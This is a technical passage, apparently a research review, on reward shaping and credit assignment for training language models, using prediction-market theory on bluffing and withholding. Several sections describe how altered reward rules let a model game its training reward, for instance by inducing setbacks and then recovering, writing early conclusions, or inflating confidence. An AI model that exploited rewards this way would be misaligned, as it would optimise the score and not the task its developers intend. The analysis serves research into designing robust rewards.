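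If the purpose is something else, such as a right answer to a mathematics problem, the developer keeps a separate outcome reward R. The running estimates provide the potential, and the last step earns R − Φ(x_T₋₁). The dice table uses this arrangement. The developer should not reward the final estimate as well, because the total would then be R + s(p_T, y) − s(p₀, y). That reward would combine two goals, and the better answer might not come with the better-scoring final estimate.

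### Errors in the intermediate estimates cancel

Any potential that a developer can compute contains errors. Suppose the potential of xₜ is too high by e. The reward for step t is then too high by γe, and the reward for step t + 1 is too low by e. The return discounts the second error by one more factor of γ, so the two cancel exactly.

Suppose the PRM in the dice problem misses the error in step 3 and gives the wrong count a potential of 0.95 instead of 0.05. Step 3 then earns +0.25 instead of −0.65, but step 4 earns −0.95 instead of −0.05, so the total is still −0.60. If the PRM instead underrates the right count at 0.80, the reward for step 3 falls to +0.10 and the reward for step 4 rises to +0.20, which also leaves the total unchanged.

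This explains how Hounwanou and colleagues could prove that bad scores from a language model leave the best policy unchanged. However, only errors in the intermediate estimates cancel. No later step subtracts an error in the outcome reward, or in the final score when that score is the outcome reward.

Rewarding a difference can also remove an error within a single step. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. The model gives a short answer just before the code runs and another after it has studied the result, and it is rewarded for the change in correctness. Writing down its conclusion early to inflate the reward would improve both answers equally and leave the difference unchanged. However, this method is not exact shaping, because it switches the reward off when the change is negative and penalizes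 harmful code through the final-answer reward instead, so the gains and losses no longer have to balance.

### Exact shaping acts as a baseline

The guarantee has a price. Exact shaping can't change what is optimal, so any benefit has to come from learning faster or more reliably.

How much benefit is there when training uses full returns? With a final potential of zero, the return from step t onward is

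Gₜ − Φ(xₜ₋₁),

where Gₜ is the return without shaping. The potentials of all later states have cancelled. The remaining one belongs to the state before step t, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged.

The table below compares this baseline with the group average in the GRPO example, where five of eight attempts succeeded. Each entry is the number that multiplies a step's update, before any rescaling.

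| Step | Right solution, group average | Right solution, shaping | With the slip, group average | With the slip, shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | +0.375 | +0.40 | −0.625 | −0.60 |
| 2. Finds 36 ways | +0.375 | +0.40 | −0.625 | −0.60 |
| 3. Counts 6 (or 5) | +0.375 | +0.30 | −0.625 | −0.70 |
| 4. Concludes | +0.375 | +0.05 | −0.625 | −0.05 |

The restatement had a step reward of zero, but its multiplier in the right solution is still +0.40, which is higher than the count's. A step's full return includes the rewards from later steps, so this credit still cancels only when averaged over many attempts. With a 60% chance of success, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.

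The improvement is in the last step, where a conclusion that follows correctly from a wrong count now receives almost no blame. The average squared multiplier, which affects how noisy the updates are, falls from 0.38 to 0.05 for a conclusion after a wrong count and from 0.15 to 0.05 for one after the right count. These reductions depend on a good potential. A poor one still gives the right update on average but can make it noisier.

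They also disappear if training already subtracts an accurate estimate of the expected return from each state. Shaping lowers both the return and this estimate by Φ(xₜ₋₁), so their difference stays the same. *Reward Shaping* states the general result that shaping does not change the advantage of any action.

### Exploration and initial values

Shaping helps some other learning methods, such as Q-learning, by acting as a set of initial guesses that influence where the agent explores. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimated return, or *Q-value*, for each action in each state, and adjusts an entry after every move. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(x). Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts. If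 the agents choose actions according to differences between Q-values, as most do, they also behave identically.

Bad guesses can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when an agent's initial values are too low, the time it takes to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, because initial values can't reflect later changes. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks, whose estimates for different states affect one another. For a language model trained on full returns, the baseline therefore explains the effect of shaping better than initial values do.

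Better exploration can help a lot when success is rare, and designers often give up the guarantee to get it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a language model to write reward functions for agents in small grid puzzles, without requiring them to be potential-based. In a puzzle where the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% of the time after the language model revised its reward function in response to trial runs. But in another puzzle, where the agent had to avoid lava, the first drafts lowered average success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revision raised it only to 54.4%. Results in that puzzle varied widely between runs.

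The most helpful potential is the best expected return achievable from each state. Klassen notes that, with this potential, the best achievable shaped return is zero everywhere. The best next step then has an expected reward of zero and every worse step has a negative expected reward, so an agent could find the best step without looking further ahead. Computing this potential exactly requires solving the task first, so designers approximate it. Ng and colleagues did this for a grid where a move has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction. They estimated the number of moves left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential.

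## One reasoner or many: who is paid and how far ahead they look

Improvement payments add up to the final score minus the opening score, whoever receives them. The incentives, however, depend on who receives which payments. Take an opening estimate p₀ and three reports, p₁, p₂ and p₃. If three traders make one report each, each does best to be honest. If one reasoner makes all three, the first two scores cancel and only the last report matters. Now suppose that Alice makes the first and third reports and Bob makes the second. Alice receives

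[s(p₁) − s(p₀)] + [s(p₃) − s(p₂)].

Bob's score, s(p₂), is subtracted from her total, and no other term cancels it. She therefore earns more when Bob's estimate is worse, and Bob bases that estimate partly on her first report.

### Bluffing and withholding

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) analyzed this Alice-Bob-Alice market under the logarithmic score. Alice can *bluff* by betting against her own information to mislead Bob and profit from his mistake. She can also *withhold* what she knows by leaving the estimate alone until her second turn.

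In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each see a different coin flip, and the market estimates the chance that both coins came up heads. The coins are fair, so the market opens at 0.25. If Alice sees tails, she knows the coins didn't both come up heads. If she honestly moves the estimate to 0, she earns ln(1/0.75) = 0.288 and has nothing left to gain.

She could instead pretend to have seen heads and move the estimate to 0.5, losing 0.405. If Bob has tails, he moves the estimate to 0 and she can't recover the loss. If he has heads and believes her, he raises the estimate to 1, and she makes an unlimited profit by lowering it to 0.

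Bob should therefore doubt her. Chen and colleagues found an equilibrium for a simplified game where Alice's first report must be either honest or the one she would make with heads. In an equilibrium, neither trader can gain by changing only their own strategy. With fair coins, Alice is honest two-thirds of the time and otherwise claims heads whatever she saw. If Bob has heads and Alice reports heads, he moves the estimate only to 0.75. If she was bluffing, correcting this earns her ln(1/0.25) = 1.386. Bob has heads half the time, so the expected profit from a bluff is −0.405 + 0.693 = 0.288, the same as from honesty.

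The next table averages over all possible coin outcomes. Its last row goes beyond the simplified game, on the assumption that Bob infers nothing from Alice's silence.

| Alice's first turn | Alice expects | Bob expects | Operator expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest, and Bob believes her | 0.216 | 0.347 | 0.562 |
| Sometimes bluffs, and Bob allows for it | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.562 |
| Leaves the estimate at 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.216 | 0.562 |

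The operator's expected cost and the final estimate are the same in every row, because Alice ends by reporting what both coins show. Bluffing and withholding shift money from Bob to Alice and make the running estimate unreliable. Anyone who acts on that estimate before Alice's last turn may be relying on 0.75 when she already knows the answer is no.

An expert who expects more information later has another reason to stay silent. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes an expert who receives clues about a number on Sunday and Tuesday, while the public receives one on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone with two different clues can average them to find the number. If the expert publishes Sunday's clue, the public has a 50% chance of working out the number on Monday. If the expert stays silent,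 there is a 75% chance that the three clues are not all the same and the expert can announce the number on Tuesday.

### When it pays to be honest early

In the coin market, Alice and Bob share a fixed expected total reward, because Alice bases her last report on everything either of them knows. Her best first report is therefore the one that minimizes Bob's expected reward. Whether that report is honest depends on how their clues are related.

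Clues are *conditionally independent* if, once the outcome is known, one clue gives no information about the other. Chen and colleagues give the example of a product made from either good or poor materials. One unit in a hundred breaks in the first month if the materials are good, and one in ten if they are poor. Each buyer knows only whether their own unit has broken. Chen and colleagues proved that when clues are conditionally independent, honest reporting at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium in a market with a finite number of turns.

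Suppose Alice and Bob each have a clue that is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the market opens at 0.5. If Alice reports honestly on her first turn, she expects to earn 0.193 and leaves 0.126 for Bob. If she waits until Bob has reported, she expects 0.126 and he gets 0.193. The second clue adds less than the first because the two overlap.

With the coins, which are independent in the ordinary sense, the second report is worth more than the first (0.347 against 0.216). Chen and colleagues proved that when clues are independent in this way, and each always affects the right estimate, honest reporting is not an equilibrium if anyone has more than one turn. A bluff reduces Alice's profit now but makes Bob's next estimate worse, and with independent clues she expects to gain more by correcting that estimate than she loses by bluffing. If trading can go on forever, no equilibrium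 reveals all the information after a finite number of trades.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extended these results to other proper scoring rules and other kinds of clues. The value of a clue is the expected improvement in the score from learning it. Clues are *substitutes* if each becomes less valuable the more a person already knows, and *complements* if each becomes more valuable. To someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together.

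In the strongest form of these definitions, the value must fall or rise even when a person learns only part of a clue. If traders' clues are substitutes in this sense, and different clues always lead to different estimates, traders reveal what they know as early as possible in every equilibrium. If the clues are complements, traders wait as long as they can. When clues are not substitutes, some order of turns has no equilibrium in which everyone reports early.

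Whether two clues are substitutes depends on the scoring rule as well as on the clues. Ban studied clues that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Under the logarithmic score, traders are honest early if the correlation between their clues is low, but under the Brier score, traders with repeated turns are never honest early. Chen and Waggoner showed that some clues are not substitutes under any scoring rule, so an operator can't always fix this by choosing a better score.

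When clues are neither substitutes nor complements, as is often the case, Alice may do best to reveal only part of what she knows. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) treats her first report as an attempt to persuade Bob to make a certain estimate. It proves that the best reporting rule she could announce and commit to is also, up to a negligible error, part of an equilibrium when she can't commit.

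### Payment rules that discourage bluffing

Several researchers have changed the payments so that traders who return still do best by being honest, but each change gives up something the original rule provides.

The simplest of Ban's three proposals pays every trader the full score of the final estimate. No trader can then gain from another's mistake, so each has the same incentive as a single reasoner making every report. But traders have no reason to report quickly, and people who know nothing can join and collect the same payment.

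Ban's second proposal pays each trader only the smallest of their improvement payments. Reporting again can only reduce a trader's expected payment, so everyone reports once. But traders still have to choose the best moment to report, and the market loses anything they learn afterward.

A third approach discourages waiting by shrinking later payments. Chen and colleagues multiply the t-th improvement payment by δᵗ⁻¹, where δ is between 0 and 1. Traders may still bluff, but with two alternating traders and independent clues, the gap between the market's estimate and the best estimate from their combined information shrinks exponentially. However, the payments no longer telescope, because the operator pays for a report at one rate and charges the next trader for it at a lower rate.

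Ban restores the cancellation by weighting each report's score according to when the trader made the report, and using the same weight when the operator pays for that report and when it charges the next trader. The weights grow over time and logarithmic scores for yes-or-no events are never positive, so reporting the same uncertain estimate later gives a lower weighted score. If the weights grow steeply enough, traders do best by reporting promptly and honestly under fairly mild conditions. The exception is when clues have a fixed relationship to each other once the outcome is known, as in the Sunday example. The total payment now also depends on when the last report arrives, so the operator is no longer paying only for accuracy.

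All of these approaches assume that traders respond sensibly to one another. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) considers a trader who leans toward whichever outcome the market currently favors. A second trader, who believes the probability is 0.4, can move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.51 at an expected loss of 0.004. The first trader then reports 0.8 instead of 0.7. The second trader expects to earn 0.382 by correcting that report to 0.4, so the bluff earns a net 0.378, compared with 0.192 for waiting and reporting once.

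Ghoneim and Williamson designed a market in which each trader does best by being honest, whatever the others do. Traders also report the estimate they would have made without outside influence. The operator compares each trader's last report with another trader's private estimate, so traders no longer gain by misleading each other. But the payments don't cancel, and the operator's worst-case loss is the number of traders multiplied by the largest payment a single improvement could earn. Under the Brier score, ten traders could cost the operator up to 10, while an ordinary market that opens at 0.5 can cost at most 0.25. Ghoneim and Williamson argue that no cheaper rule gives the same guarantee.

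### When the first fact earns nothing

Sometimes honest traders can't find the answer even though their combined information determines it. Suppose Alice and Bob each know one fair bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether the two bits differ (their *exclusive or*). Whatever Alice's bit is, Bob's is equally likely to match it, so each of them honestly estimates the probability at 0.5. They can both keep reporting 0.5 forever without learning anything from each other.

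*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) showed that this kind of obstacle determines whether a market is sure to reach the right estimate eventually. A question is *separable* if, whenever its answer is still uncertain, at least one trader might hold a clue that changes their estimate. For separable questions, in every equilibrium, the market estimate approaches the one that all the clues together support as the number of turns grows without limit. For any other question, some starting beliefs have an equilibrium in which it does not.

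The proof uses an imaginary observer who knows the traders' strategies but sees only their reports. The observer's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the answer was still uncertain, some trader could expect a profit from correcting the estimate, and this profit would not shrink toward zero in later rounds. A trader who kept passing up that profit would not be maximizing their earnings, so this can't happen in equilibrium. The coin question, unlike the exclusive-or question, is separable, so bluffing can delay the right estimate but can't prevent it if trading continues.

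One solution is to open a second market on the missing fact. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) describes a local voter who knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and an analyst who knows only whether winning or losing there will get the candidate elected. In a market on the election alone, both estimate the candidate's chance of being elected at 0.5. With another market on the caucus, the voter can report the caucus result, and the analyst can then work out whether the candidate will be elected.

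Now suppose one reasoner investigates both bits. Finding the first leaves the estimate at 0.5, so the improvement payment is zero. Finding the second makes the answer certain and earns ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.693. Chen and Waggoner use this case as an example of complements, since either bit is worthless alone but the two together settle the question. The order doesn't matter, because the second bit found always earns the whole payment.

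A *lemma*, an intermediate result in a proof, can work like the first bit. The solver needs it, but the estimate of the final answer may not change until a later step uses it.

If separate people did the two steps and each received only their own payment, nobody would have a reason to find the first bit. Galanis and Mikhalishchev found a similar problem when they extended Ostrovsky's model to traders who can buy information. The market can get stuck if no available information would immediately earn any trader enough to cover its cost.

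### Full-return and myopic credit

A single reasoner that receives both rewards has a reason to find the first bit, because it makes the 0.693 possible. Bluffing isn't a problem either, since the reasoner would lose reward for its own false estimates. Bluffing could become a problem if a developer divided the reasoning between two models and rewarded each only for its own improvements.

However, even when one model receives all the payments, training can use them in different ways. *Full-return credit* evaluates each step by its own reward plus all later rewards, while *myopic credit* uses only the step's own reward, as if a different trader had made each report.

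Suppose a model can take two steps before its estimate becomes final. It can work out both bits, or start with a rough cue, such as the wording of the question, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Using the cue leaves time to work out only one bit, which doesn't improve the estimate. The expected rewards for improvement are as follows.

| First step | Second step | Payment for the first | Payment for the second | Return from the first |
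|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds one bit | Finds the other bit | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Uses the cue | Finds one bit | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |

Suppose the model initially chooses each option half the time and training subtracts the average credit as a baseline. With full-return credit, the average for the first step is 0.388. Finding a bit gets a multiplier of +0.305 and using the cue gets −0.305 on average, so the model learns to work out the bits. With myopic credit, the average is 0.041. Finding a bit gets −0.041 and using the cue gets +0.041 on average, so the model learns to use the cue. It would learn to use even a cue that was right only 51% of the time, because any immediate improvement earns more than the zero credit given for finding a bit.

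Rewarding improvements therefore preserves outcome incentives only with full-return credit. With myopic credit, the goal at each step is to make the next estimate, rather than the final one, score as well as possible.

The shaping formula leads to the same conclusion. Myopic credit amounts to a discount factor of 0, so the matching shaping reward is 0 × Φ(xₜ) − Φ(xₜ₋₁) = −Φ(xₜ₋₁). This reward is the same whatever step the model takes, so it can't influence that step. A plain difference in scores can, because it depends on the step, and under myopic credit no later reward cancels that influence.

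In an intermediate case, training discounts later rewards but the developer still rewards plain differences. Finding the first bit then has a return of 0.693γ, which exceeds the cue's 0.082 when γ is above about 0.12. The later the reward comes, the higher γ has to be. With γ = 0.9, a fact that brings no reward until 21 steps later is worth less than the cue.

Myopic credit is attractive because it assigns credit more precisely. With no baseline, the restatement in the correct dice solution would get a multiplier of zero instead of +0.40. But the first bit also gets zero, so a necessary lemma gets the same credit as a restatement.

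How much this matters depends on whether the facts are substitutes or complements. Chen and Waggoner studied how to choose a limited number of facts to learn. If the facts are substitutes, efficient methods can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible improvement. The standard one picks whichever fact helps most at each point, much as a myopic learner would. For complements, no efficient method can guarantee any fraction of the best result, even when all the facts are independent fair bits.

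Myopic credit does work with the ideal potential, the best expected final score the model can still reach. In the example, this is 0 at the start, because the model can become certain by finding both bits, and it stays 0 after the first bit. After the cue it falls to −0.611, the expected score of an honest estimate that is right 70% of the time. Finding a bit now earns 0 and using the cue earns −0.611, so even a myopic learner chooses the bit. But the developer has to know beforehand that the first bit will be useful, whereas with full-return credit the model can discover this through trial and error.

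Unlike full-return credit, myopic credit also gives the model an incentive to report honest intermediate estimates. Each estimate affects only one reward that counts, and under a strictly proper score, only an honest estimate maximizes the expected reward. A developer who wants a trustworthy running estimate may therefore prefer myopic credit, and some safety researchers favor it because it gives a model no incentive to plan for later rewards. But the model may then choose steps that never lead to the answer, even though its estimates are honest.

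## Changes to the payment rule that create new incentives

Improvement payments preserve outcome incentives because the intermediate scores cancel in the total. Developers often alter the payments, for example to avoid penalizing setbacks or to favor short solutions. If the scores no longer cancel completely, part of an intermediate score remains, and a policy can increase its total reward by influencing that score. A trained model may not learn to do this, so a broken guarantee is not in itself evidence of exploitation.

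The table compares four rules on three sequences of estimates. Each sequence starts from 0.5, the event happens, and the score is logarithmic.

| What the rule pays for | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change in score | 0.588 | 0.588 | −0.223 |
| Gains only | 0.588 | 1.147 | 0.588 |
| New highs only | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| Every change, discounted by 0.9 per step | 0.588 | 0.490 | −0.094 |

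### Paying only for gains

Suppose the developer pays for each rise in the score and ignores each fall. The total is then

s(p_T) − s(p₀) + (the sum of all the falls).

In the running example, the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 would have carried a penalty of 0.560. Removing that penalty raises the total reward from 0.588 to 1.147, so falling and then recovering earns a higher reward than going straight to 0.9.

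A forecaster can profit from this change without knowing anything about the event. If the forecaster moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 and back, the first move earns 0.336 if the event happens, and the second earns 0.511 if it doesn't. Ten round trips therefore earn at least 3.36, more than an outcome reward of 1.

When the score is a measured chance of success, to earn extra reward the model has to write something that lowers the chance and then raises it. In the dice problem, it could count 5 ways and then correct the mistake. The chance of success would go from 0.70 to 0.05 and then to 0.95, so the correction would earn 0.90. A model that counted correctly the first time would go straight from 0.70 to 0.95 and earn 0.25.

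TACO, the image-reading method, also rewards only gains in correctness from before the code runs to afterward. Feng and colleagues score a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1. They give only one reward per solution, so the model can't collect it repeatedly by switching between wrong and right answers.

A model trained with TACO could still gain by postponing its conclusion until after the code, because TACO, unlike exact shaping, doesn't reward the earlier reasoning for reaching a right answer. A model that is right from the start earns a difference of 0, while one that is wrong before the code and right afterward earns 2. Both earn the same reward for the final answer. The incentive is small, since the difference has a weight of 0.15 against 1 for the outcome, and the published results show no sign that the model exploited it. Responses shortened during training from about 720 to 640 tokens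 (the word fragments that language models read and write). Average accuracy on twelve benchmarks was 68.1%, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier model of the same type.

Feng and colleagues call their appeal to the shaping theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" because training rescales the rewards within each group and because the early answer only roughly measures the state's value. The second reason would not matter under exact shaping, where errors in intermediate potentials cancel.

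Feng and colleagues found a problem when they added the two answers' scores instead of subtracting one from the other. A model can raise the sum by writing its conclusion early. Under this rule, accuracy during training rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO, which they attribute to the model exploiting the early answer. On a five-benchmark subset, the summed version averaged 67.5% and the full method 72.0%.

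### Paying only for new highs

A developer can stop the round trips by paying only when the score exceeds its previous maximum. The payments then add up to

(the highest score reached) − s(p₀).

The reasoner earns nothing for recovering from a setback until its score passes its previous peak. But it keeps the full reward for reaching that peak even if its estimate later gets worse. In the last column of the table, the estimate ends at 0.4, below where it started, and the total reward is still 0.588.

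This rule is easy to exploit when the model states its own estimates. A forecaster can report 0.99 and then 0.01. One of the two reports gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.99, so the total is ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.683, just short of the 0.693 that a perfect forecast would earn. When the score is the probability that the model gives to the true answer, the model can use a similar strategy by considering each possible answer in turn, as in "suppose the answer is 1/6". The probability of the true answer may then peak when the model considers it, even if the model ends up choosing another.

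According to Feng and colleagues, *Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards each step of a text solution with a "watermarked" gain, which is based on new highs in the score. They object that this reward can't penalize a harmful step. A separate outcome reward can, but the total still includes the highest score, so the goals of the two rewards may conflict.

### Discounting plain differences

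In the third change, the developer pays for every gain and loss, but training discounts later payments. As with plain differences in potential, a share of every intermediate score then stays in the total:

(1 − γ)[s(p₁) + γs(p₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²s(p_T₋₁)] + γᵀ⁻¹s(p_T) − s(p₀).

With three estimates and γ = 0.9, the weights on their scores are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. The weights always add to 1, so the reasoner receives a weighted average of all its scores, minus the opening score.

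Every estimate now has a positive weight, so under a strictly proper score the reasoner does best to report each one honestly. Repeating the last estimate also leaves the total unchanged, because the repetition only splits that estimate's weight in two, so the reasoner has no reason to pad its work.

The drawback is that this change favors early improvements in the estimate, which can lead the reasoner to choose a rough cue over facts that would settle the question many steps later.

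### A discount that depends on length

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, put the discount into the reward instead of the return. They divide a solution into segments and, after each one, make the model answer immediately several times. The share of right answers is the potential. The shaping reward for segment t is

γₜΦ(xₜ) − Φ(xₜ₋₁),

where γₜ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Adding these rewards without a further discount gives

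γ_TΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀) − [(1 − γ₁)Φ(x₁) + … + (1 − γ_T₋₁)Φ(x_T₋₁)].

The leftover term now has a minus sign, so it penalizes intermediate confidence. The total therefore favors short segments and late rises, whereas discounting plain differences favors early rises. Suppose the model checks its count in the dice problem when the chance of success is already 0.95. If the check doesn't change that chance but is long enough to lower γₜ to 0.9, it earns 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.095. An equally long restatement when the chance is 0.60 earns −0.060.

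Ai and colleagues change the incentives deliberately, because the outcome reward does not penalize long solutions. They prove a weaker guarantee, that every correct solution earns more reward than every wrong one if the weight on shaping is below 0.5. They use a weight of 0.3.

A less accurate policy can have a higher return even when every right solution earns more than every wrong one. Suppose each solution has a single segment and wrong solutions earn 0. A policy that is right 80% of the time and earns 0.9 for each right solution averages 0.72, while one that is right 75% of the time and earns 1.1 for each right solution averages 0.825.

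The experiments show no such loss of accuracy. On five mathematics benchmarks, *SHAPE* raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% with GRPO to 54.7% and shortened its average response from 6,111 to 4,165 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 74.4% to 77.5% and also wrote shorter responses.

When Ai and colleagues let the discount γₜ fall as low as 0.7, responses became much shorter and performance collapsed. They explain that with γₜ = 0.7, a segment that raises the chance of success from 5/8 to 7/8 has a shaping reward of −0.013. This negative reward matters because training credits each segment with only the outcome and its own shaping reward. With full-return credit, later rewards could compensate for it. The explanation may be incomplete, because by the same calculation any discount below 0.875 can penalize progress near the end of a solution,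 yet a minimum of 0.8 did not cause a collapse.

Ai and colleagues also suspect that models exploit a rival method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT). In their account, MRT multiplies each segment's update by

R + α[R − Φ(xₜ₋₁)],

where R is the outcome reward and α a weight. They argue that a model can lower its own chance of success to earn a larger bonus for recovering. In MRT training, the share of segments that lowered the chance of success spiked late, while with *SHAPE* it declined steadily.

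The formula doesn't support this explanation. It uses the potential of the state before the segment, which acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. A recovery gets a larger multiplier after a setback, but recoveries are rarer then, and the segment that caused the setback gets no credit for the larger multiplier. The spikes show that the model took more harmful steps, but not that those steps earned it more reward.

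### Keeping the reward for confidence

Exact shaping takes back the accumulated potential at the end. Many methods for training search agents leave this out. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, describe one of them, IGPO, in which a language model answers a question after several rounds of searching. Each turn except the last earns the rise in the probability that the model gives to the true answer. The last turn earns the outcome reward. If Pₜ is this probability after turn t, the undiscounted total is

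R + P_T₋₁ − P₀.

With exact shaping, the last turn's reward would be R − P_T₋₁, and the total would be R − P₀. IGPO's total is higher by P_T₋₁, so it rewards confidence in the true answer just before the last turn, even if the final answer is wrong.

The harm this does depends on what P measures. If P_T₋₁ were exactly the chance that the last turn gives a right answer, its expected value would equal the expected outcome reward. The expected total would then be twice the expected outcome reward, minus P₀, so the same policies would be best.

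IGPO instead takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. A three-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5, although the model would write all three only 12.5% of the time. The measure also covers only one wording of the answer, so a model may be able to make that wording more likely without getting better at choosing the right answer.

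Suppose one policy answers correctly 80% of the time with an average P_T₋₁ of 0.5, and another answers correctly 75% of the time with an average of 0.7. Before P₀ is subtracted, the first receives an average reward of 1.30 and the second 1.45, so the less accurate policy receives more reward. The guarantee therefore fails, but Chen and colleagues do not report a model that learned to exploit the extra term.

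### A claimed guarantee that fails at the end

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim to preserve the best policies while rewarding the quality of reasoning. They trained a reward model on 103,000 pairs of solutions, all with right answers, to recognize the better-organized and more carefully justified one. The policy's reward is

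R × (0.8 + 0.2q),

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the quality score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A right solution therefore earns between 0.8 and 1.

The proof treats the quality bonus as a sum of shaping rewards. Most terms cancel, but the final quality score remains, multiplied by γᵀ. This violates the terminal condition because the remaining term differs between endings. Under the new reward, a correct solution with q = 0.9 earns 0.98 and one with q = 0.5 earns 0.90, while both earn 1 under the original reward. A policy that always writes the second solution is therefore optimal under the original reward but not under the new one.

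Another gap in the proof is that its potential is not a function of the text so far. The potential is zero at every step of a solution that will end in a wrong answer, and positive only if the answer will be right, but the same unfinished solution can lead to either ending.

The best policy under the new reward always answers correctly if the model can always write the highest-scoring solution to a problem and at least one right solution exists, because wrong answers earn nothing. A model with limited ability may have to choose between accuracy and quality. For example, being right 90% of the time with q = 0.2 earns 0.756 on average, which is less than the 0.833 earned by being right 85% of the time with q = 0.9.

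Compared with training on right answers alone, the quality bonus raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy from 27.9% to 31.8% on five general and scientific benchmarks and from 20.4% to 24.2% on five mathematical ones. Two other models also improved. Zhang and colleagues chose a reward that favors some right solutions over others, and it appears to have helped, but the shaping theorem doesn't explain why.

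### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. The division keeps updates similar in size. For a problem with a known answer and a single reward per solution, dividing multiplies every update in the group by the same positive number, so it changes how much each problem counts but not which solutions training favors.

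Forecasts are different, because the standard deviation depends on what happens. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of a group's forecasts are 0.88 and half are 0.92. With the Brier score, the higher forecasts do better by 0.008 if the event happens and worse by 0.072 if it doesn't. On average these balance exactly:

0.9 × 0.008 − 0.1 × 0.072 = 0.

Training therefore favors neither forecast. After division by the standard deviation, the higher forecasts score 2 more than the lower ones if the event happens and 2 less if it doesn't. The average difference is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 in favor of the higher forecasts, so training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

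*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for any number of outcomes, extending an earlier result for yes-or-no events.

1. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation that the model's scores would have if k happened.
2. If k happens, every forecast in the group receives its score for k. In a large group, GRPO divides these scores by about σ(k) + ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
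3. The average update is therefore the one that the undivided score would give if the probability of each outcome were proportional to q(k)/(σ(k) + ε).
4. A strictly proper score makes the true probabilities the best report, so the divided score makes these altered probabilities the best report instead. The two agree only if σ(k) is the same for every outcome.

In the example, σ is 0.004 if the event happens and 0.036 if it doesn't. Ignoring ε, the altered probability is

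(0.9/0.004) / (0.9/0.004 + 0.1/0.036) = 0.988.

The division pulls a model that already forecasts about 0.9 toward 0.988, and this target moves as the forecasts change. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Subtracting the average is harmless because it only scales the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size.

Ye and colleagues tested this by training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division, once with the Brier score and once with the logarithmic score. In both cases, the division made the forecasts progressively worse by both scores, while the model picked the right outcome about as often. The forecasts got worse mainly because their probabilities matched actual frequencies less closely, and they became too extreme, as in the example. The update itself pushed the model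 toward the wrong forecast, so the model didn't have to find a way to exploit the reward.

The full method did well without the division. The model searched the news at several dates before each event was settled and received the Brier score of each forecast as its reward. On 230 new events, its average Brier score (here, lower is better) fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. A version that carried notes from one date to the next did no better, with a Brier score of 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because each forecast was trained only on its own score, so the model earned nothing for writing notes that helped later forecasts, which is the weakness of myopic credit.

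### Rescaling each turn separately

Rescaling rewards can also affect how many turns a search agent takes. IGPO pools the rewards from all turns and all attempts at a question, subtracts the pool's average from each reward, and divides by the pool's standard deviation. It then takes a discounted sum of the results, so each extra turn subtracts the average once more. If the average reward is 0.2, a turn that doesn't change the estimate counts as −0.2 before the division. If every attempt fails and most turns lower the probability of the true answer, the average is negative, and a turn that doesn't change the estimate counts as a gain.

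*A2TGPO* compares the gain at each turn only with gains at the same turn in other attempts at the question. This makes sense because Chen and colleagues found that contexts are more alike at the same turn (average similarity 0.62) than at different turns (0.38). A gain that is average for its turn now counts as zero, so the number of turns matters less.

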